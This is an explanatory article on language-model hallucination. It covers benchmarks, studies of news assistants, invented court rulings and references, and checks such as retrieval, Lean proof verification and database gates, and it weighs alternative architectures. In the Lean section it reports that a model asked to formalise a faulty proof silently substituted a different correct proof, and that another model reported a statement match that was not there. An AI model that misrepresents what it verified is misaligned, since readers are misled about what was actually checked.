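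The cause of the drop is harder to identify. Google did not disclose the architecture details or training methods of Gemini 3 Pro, and the benchmark results do not show what Google changed afterwards. It may have rewarded abstention during post-training, trained the model to check its answers while reasoning, or added separate software that blocks doubtful answers. The first two would change the language model itself, but the third would improve only the system around it, so critics such as Marcus could reasonably say the model was as unreliable as before.

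Accuracy stayed nearly constant while wrong answers fell by almost half, so the change was probably in how the model decides whether to answer, not in how much it knows. That would support Kalai and colleagues, who attribute much of hallucination to grading. But a new model usually differs from the old one in several ways, and only a developer who changed one thing at a time and disclosed it could show which change mattered.

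Test scores can also reflect more than one model. When Anthropic's safety software flags a request to Fable 5.1, the company's servers pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. When the original Fable 5 was tested on AA-Omniscience, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions. The scores fairly measure what a customer receives, but they are less useful as evidence about a particular model.

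A model with a low hallucination rate can also still lack many facts. Argon withheld a full answer to about half the questions in November, presumably because it lacked the information to answer them. The theory of rare facts would predict this for a model that has learned to abstain. The remaining 2% of wrong answers may be harder to remove if they come from things the model learned incorrectly, because it would then give them with high confidence.

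### From test questions to everyday use

Most people's questions are much easier than those in AA-Omniscience. Suppose that one in twenty of a user's questions is as hard as those in the test, and that every model gets 0.5% of the easier ones wrong. (Both numbers are invented.) The overall share of wrong answers would be:

Fable 5.1: 0.05 × 22% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 1.6%

Argon: 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 0.6%

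The two rates differ tenfold on the test but less than threefold in use, where both are low. A lawyer or doctor who asks mainly specialised questions would see rates much closer to those on the test.

Other differences make ordinary use riskier. People seldom tell a chatbot that abstaining is better than being wrong, and a model that is cautious when told this may be less so otherwise. People also ask for long reports, in which errors accumulate even if the error rate per claim is small, and hold long conversations, in which a model may build on its earlier mistakes. HalluHard covers these conditions better than a test of short questions, but a model that ranks high on one test may not rank high on another.

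### Assistants that answer questions about the news

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest study of chatbots' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

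The 45% figure includes problems with missing context and with separating fact from opinion, so Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, overstates the finding when it says AI assistants misrepresent news content in 45% of cases. Sourcing was the most common problem. It was seriously deficient in 31% of answers, for example because the assistant gave no source or attributed a claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. About 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including outdated information and invented details.

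Even 20% is a high rate for systems that could look up the news, and the journalists were well placed to notice errors involving their own organisations' coverage. But they knew which assistant had written each answer, and this could have influenced their judgements. The answers also date from mid-2025 and came from the free versions most people used then, so the study doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

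### Invented court rulings, books and references

Fabricated court rulings are the best-documented harm, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases a brief cites. The New York brief of 2023 was an early example. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since kept a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases from around the world, many involving people who represented themselves.

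Those numbers cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI in the same period. The count would rise with use even if the models improved. The count also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing.

Similar cases have occurred in publishing and consulting. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list from an outside supplier. Ten of the fifteen books on it did not exist, although their authors were real. The writer admitted using AI and not checking the result. That October, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

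Such cases continued in 2026. In January GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It reported 100 invented references in 51 of the papers, or about 1%. If the papers averaged 40 references each, about one reference in 1,900 was invented. This rate is low, but experts in the technology wrote the papers, which had also passed peer review. In February the technology site *Ars Technica* withdrew an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a real software developer.

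In all of these cases, someone published or filed the output without checking it, so the cases reflect people's habits as well as the models' error rates. All of them predate the models that led the benchmarks in late 2026. Most involve errors that a reader could detect with a quick search for the book, ruling or quotation. An error that is harder to check, such as a wrong figure for the heating value of coal coke, is much less likely to come to the attention of a newspaper or a judge.

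## What outside checks and new architectures would change

A search would have exposed most of the invented rulings and books, and developers can build that search into a system. They can also connect a language model to software that checks proofs or blocks unsupported claims. Critics who think these additions are not enough want to replace the next-token predictor at the core.

### Looking up the answer

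Retrieval gives a language model documents to read before it answers. Software splits a collection of documents into passages, and a small network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds their text to the prompt. The model then writes its answer in the usual way. With web search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the model can read them and search again.

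Retrieval can remove errors that come from missing or forgotten facts. Tomas Wrede's birthday was not in the training text, but if a town register lists it, a model that finds the entry only has to copy the date. Retrieval also lets a model use facts newer than its training data.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, measured the gain from retrieval on questions about rivers in the United States. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, answered 50.1% correctly without retrieval and 89.5% with five retrieved passages per question. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from a single run and the question counts don't match. The model answered 12,174 questions without retrieval and 23,781 with it, but the paper describes a set of only 17,726. The 39-point gain is probably real, but its exact size is unreliable.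 The questions also came from structured data about the same rivers, so their answers are easier to find than the answers to most questions people ask.

Several things can still go wrong. Suppose a search finds a page that states an answer for 95% of questions, the page is right 98% of the time, and the model reports it correctly 97% of the time. (These rates are invented.) The share of right answers is:

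0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90

If the model abstains when the search finds nothing, it still gives a wrong answer to about 5% of the questions. Those errors include misreporting accurate sources and repeating mistakes from inaccurate ones. If it guesses when the search finds nothing, the error rate is close to 10%.

Measured hallucination rates are often worse, as in the HalluHard test. Ackermann and Emanuilov cite a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools that used retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Legal questions are harder for retrieval than a question about the length of a river, because the answer may depend on several rulings taken together.

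### Letting a computer check a proof

In mathematics, software can check a model's reasoning as well as give it text to work from. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it sounds.

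An unreliable model can produce reliable proofs this way. Suppose a model's attempts at a hard theorem are right only 2% of the time, and it keeps trying until one passes. It will need about 50 attempts, but if the checker never accepts a wrong proof, the one that passes is right. Now suppose that the checker is a second language model, which approves every right proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. The share of approved proofs that are right is then:

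0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.67

A third of the approved proofs are wrong, even though the second model catches 99% of the bad attempts.

Lean rejects a false step even if the model makes the same mistake every time, so it catches errors that sampling several answers cannot. It also stops small errors from multiplying over a long argument, as LeCun feared they would. The extra work can be modest. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids, and another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it.

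### What a Lean proof does not guarantee

Lean will compile a file in which the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a whole project can therefore compile while its main theorem depends on a gap. Software can find these gaps, but it is much harder to determine whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between an OpenAI mathematics manuscript and its Lean version. The manuscript, HyperbolicObstruction, claims that a two-dimensional object with certain properties exists. The Lean version omits the condition that the object is two-dimensional, so the object it proves to exist may have a different number of dimensions. OpenAI's notes on the project disclose the omission. But when Shen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare the claim with the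 full Lean project, it missed the difference and reported a match.

The omission is easy to miss because the main theorem is a single line that refers to definitions elsewhere. Shen and colleagues built a tool that follows those references, and it picked out 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations as the ones that determine what the theorem means. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) mentions a similar reduction, from 227 items to 14, in a project on Brownian motion. People still have to read the definitions, but they can leave checking the proof to Lean.

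A Lean proof also doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a true statement with a faulty proof. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as:

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

That is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative on the stated range. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to turn the faulty proof into Lean code, it returned a different proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted that one. Someone who saw only the faulty proof and was told that Lean had verified it would have trusted an argument that Lean never checked.

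The same thing happened on a larger scale with the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as both a written paper and Lean code. At one step, the paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean code uses *m* + 5. The Lean result is weaker there because it requires an extra derivative. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

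Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating every mathematical text faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This argument covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations fail.

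### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

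Shen and colleagues count Lean projects for only 173 of the manuscripts, or 24%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure of about 42%, but that is a share of the main results, not of the manuscripts. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

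| | With a Lean project | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 173 | 549 |
| Withdrawn by October 7 | 0 | 3 |
| What readers still have to check | That the formal statement matches the claim, and the written argument if they want to rely on it | Everything |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. By itself, this is weak evidence that Lean works, because about 76% of the manuscripts had no Lean project, and a single error placed at random would have landed among them about three times out of four. Lean would have rejected a proof in which a wrong sign broke a step, which is a better reason to trust the formalized results.

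For the other manuscripts, readers depend on the model and on whatever people have had time to check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

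The release also leaves out evidence that would help measure hallucination. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. The model's attempts at those problems might show how often it admitted failure and how often it confidently presented a false proof. The prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open, so it did not encourage the model to admit failure.

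OpenAI's earlier work gives some idea of the risk of publishing proofs without a checker. In February 2026 it published attempts at the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that at least five were probably correct, but that experts had found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about. In August the company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result. Lean can't check claims about a problem's history, however. OpenAI had claimed that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

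Lean also doesn't check whether people can understand a proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library. Many of the intermediate claims, which should organize the argument, therefore only made it longer.

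### A gate made from a database

Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle extends this kind of check to facts about the world. Its knowledge graph is a database of 118,047 statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Colorado River, length, 2,334,000 metres". Most came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

When a user asks a question, the software finds the relevant part of the graph and gives it to a language model, which writes an answer. Other software turns the answer into statements of the same three-part form and looks up each one in the graph. It also checks the statements against rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any statement is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the user sees "I don't know" instead of the answer.

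The system answered 89.1% of the questions about rivers correctly, and no false answers got through. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another, it scored 89.0%, again without false answers. Taken at face value, the results for 1,000 questions about rivers would be:

| System | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 895 | 105 | 0 |
| Retrieval with the Licensing Oracle | 891 | 0 | 109 |

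The zero follows largely from the design, so the trade is less impressive than it looks. The gate lets a statement through only if it is in the graph, and the correct answers came from the same structured data, so a statement that passes and answers the question can hardly count as wrong. The abstention score is perfect for a similar reason. Ackermann and Emanuilov counted an abstention as appropriate if the graph did not support the blocked claim.

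The truth of the answers therefore depends on the graph. A language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, so the gate could let through a hallucination already in the graph. The experiment also assumed that the software extracts every claim perfectly from the model's sentences. In practice, it could misread a false sentence as a true one in the graph. The rules rejected only half of the statements that broke them, so most of the protection must have come from the lookup.

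The gate also blocks inferences. If the graph records that one river flows into a second, and that the second flows into the Gulf of Mexico, a person can infer that water from the first river reaches the Gulf. The Licensing Oracle checks single statements, so it would withhold that conclusion unless someone had entered it. It also can't identify which of several rivers called Colorado a user means, or handle facts that change over time.

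Ackermann and Emanuilov call the design necessary as well as sufficient for structured subjects, though they concede that other architectures might work. Their evidence against training as an alternative is thin. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer "I don't know", and only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. But the model's accuracy was 8.6%, well below the 20% they give for random guessing. A result that far below chance suggests a problem with the training or the answer format, and it is weak evidence about what a larger model could learn.

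### Filling in blanks instead of writing in order

Diffusion language models change the least of the proposed replacements. The network is usually still a transformer, and it is trained to restore words hidden at random in a text. To write an answer, it starts with only blanks and fills in several at a time until none are left. Some versions also erase the words they gave the lowest probability and try again.

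A model that doesn't write from left to right might avoid committing to a claim too early. It could settle on "no record" before it had written "Tomas Wrede was born on", or replace a false claim once the rest of the answer contradicted it. Learning to predict words from the text on both sides should also help with the reversal curse, the difficulty of recalling a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which it was learned. In 2025 LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a Chinese poem.

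Filling several blanks at the same time can create new errors, however. Suppose a diffusion model knows how common each month and each day of the month is among birthdays, and fills in both for Wrede in a single pass. Because it chooses them independently, it may combine a month with a day that the month does not have. The chance of a date like February 30 or June 31 is:

(28/365) × (29/365) + (120/365) × (7/365) ≈ 0.012

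The first term covers February paired with the 29th, 30th or 31st (ignoring leap years), and the second covers the four 30-day months paired with the 31st. About one answer in 80 would name a date that doesn't exist. A model that wrote the month first could avoid this, and so could a diffusion model that used a second pass.

Even a date that exists would almost certainly be wrong. A diffusion model trained on the same text has no more information about Wrede, and Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to it too. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, presented in May 2025, matched a small conventional model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on several programming tests. But it scored 40.4% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 56.5% for the conventional model. These are old scores for an early version, and they count only correct answers, so they don't show how often it would have stated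 a falsehood instead of abstaining.

### Scoring whole answers

An energy-based model assigns a number, called the energy, to each pairing of a question with a possible answer. A low energy means the two fit together well. To answer a question, the system searches for an answer with low energy, often by starting with a rough guess and improving it in small steps. It can spend longer on harder questions.

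If the energy depends on the whole answer, a contradiction anywhere can raise it. For example, an energy function that had learned how dates and lifetimes fit together would assign a high energy to an account of Galileo teaching Aristotle. The search would then move towards an answer in which the two men never met.

The contrast with present models is smaller than it sounds. An energy *E* can be turned into a probability for each answer *y* to a question *x*:

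P(y | x) = e^−E(x, y) / Σ e^−E(x, y′)

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y′*. The conversion also works in the other direction. Any language model already assigns an energy to every whole answer, namely −ln P, so the difference lies in how researchers train the network and how the system searches.

A low energy means an answer fits what the network has learned, but what it has learned may be false. If the training data mostly repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, the myth may have the lowest energy. For Wrede, all 365 dates would have about the same energy, and the search would stop at whichever it reached first. A program could treat such a tie as a sign of ignorance and abstain, but it could do the same when a language model's probabilities are flat.

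In 2025 Alexi Gladstone and colleagues trained transformers that score candidate predictions and refine them over several steps. They reported that the models predicted text better when given extra steps. This is encouraging, but a model can predict text well and still state many falsehoods, as the theory of rare facts shows.

### Predicting what happens next in the world

LeCun's proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), does not learn mainly by predicting words. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to build systems based on world models.

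A JEPA learns from pairs such as the beginning and the continuation of a video. One network turns the beginning into a list of numbers, s_x, and another turns the continuation into a second list, s_y. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out the second list from the first. In a simple version, training reduces the distance between the prediction and the actual list:

penalty = ‖s_y − predictor(s_x, z)‖²

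Here *z* stands for anything else that affects the outcome, such as a robot's action. The networks could make the penalty zero just by turning every video into the same list. Researchers prevent this by, for example, updating the second network only slowly or penalizing lists that vary too little.

If a ball rolls behind a box, the system can represent the ball's position and speed and ignore the pattern on the carpet, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel. It can then plan by trying out actions in its model and choosing the ones whose predicted result is closest to a goal. LeCun wants a system to plan its answers in a similar way, by searching for one that meets its objectives.

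JEPA could help with errors that come from a poor understanding of how things work. A system that represented the objects in a story might not move a flashlight from the drawer to the shelf, as GPT-4 did in one of Ackermann and Emanuilov's examples. JEPA is attractive for video because it saves effort by leaving out details that nothing else predicts, but this is a drawback for rare facts such as a stranger's birthday. A JEPA that answered questions about people would still need to store birthdays somewhere or look them up.

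The best-known results come from Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in laboratories absent from its training data could then use it to pick up and put down objects. These results are good evidence that the method can learn something useful about physical actions, but they don't measure how often a system states falsehoods about court rulings or birthdays.

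### Neural networks joined to rules

Marcus, by contrast, wants to combine neural networks with the older approach to AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He told Hoffmann that language models resemble what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System One, which is fast and automatic, while the older approach resembles the slower, deliberate System Two. Marcus thinks a machine with both would be imperfect but much better than current AI in many respects.

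In a typical design, a neural network translates a question into symbols and a program does the reasoning. Ackermann and Emanuilov mention LINC, a system from 2023 in which a language model turns sentences into formal logic and a theorem prover works out what follows. For the question about Galileo's lessons, the symbols might include the two men's birth and death dates and a rule that a teacher and a pupil must have been alive at the same time. From these, the program would find the contradiction every time, regardless of which words often appear near the two names.

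That would remove errors of inference when the facts and rules are correct. It would also address Marcus's chess example, because the rule that a queen can't jump over a knight would block the move. It wouldn't supply missing facts, though a database at least shows when an entry is missing.

The translation can go wrong, as it did in the Lean version of HyperbolicObstruction. People can also write false rules. Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest a rule that claims of philosophical influence should be consistent in time, for instance because the two lives overlap. A program that applied this rule strictly would consistently block the true statement that Aristotle influenced Thomas Aquinas, who lived some 1,500 years later.

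Marcus's main example of success is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The result is strong, but the scientific task is narrow, and AlphaFold relies heavily on a large neural network trained on known structures. It can also hallucinate. Its developers reported in 2024 that AlphaFold 3, which uses diffusion, could invent plausible structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, and they changed its training data to reduce this.

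Marcus himself told Hoffmann that the combination would not produce a system that can observe something and build a structured model of how it works, though it might be a step towards one. He would test such a system by asking it to watch a new film and explain why the characters acted as they did, a task that no set of hand-written rules would cover.

### Is a language model with a checker still the old paradigm?

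If a new paradigm means replacing the trained next-token predictor at the core of a system, connecting a language model to Lean doesn't create one, because the same predictor still writes the proof and Lean only accepts or rejects it. A diffusion model would count as new, even though it learns from the same text and would have no more information about Wrede. Under this definition, the size of a design change is a poor guide to how many false statements it would remove.

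Marcus uses looser terms. If AlphaFold is neurosymbolic, then a language model with Lean fits that description even better, because Lean works entirely by explicit rules. He could reasonably say that the 173 formalized manuscripts support his approach, since the guarantee comes from the symbolic part. A defender of language models could answer that the model found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, while Lean contributed no ideas. They would disagree only about which part deserves the credit, since they would agree about what each part does.

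Developers can also train a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts one of its proofs. The model may then write more correct proofs even when Lean is no longer connected, because the checker has helped to shape its weights. Hicks and colleagues would still object that the model's task is to produce suitable text. But if this training makes the model more likely to assert statements because it registers them as true, then by the functional test the model itself, not just the system around it, has gained some regard for truth.

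The dispute is substantive where no outside checker exists. A lawyer's software can confirm that a ruling exists, but it has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for deciding whether the ruling supports her argument. The same is true of most medical advice, history and news. Here a system with tools still depends largely on the language model itself, so critics have good reason to ask whether a different architecture would do better. To find out, researchers could train a conventional language model and a rival on the same data, give them the same search tools and the same penalty for wrong answers, and compare them on questions that no database or proof checker can settle.
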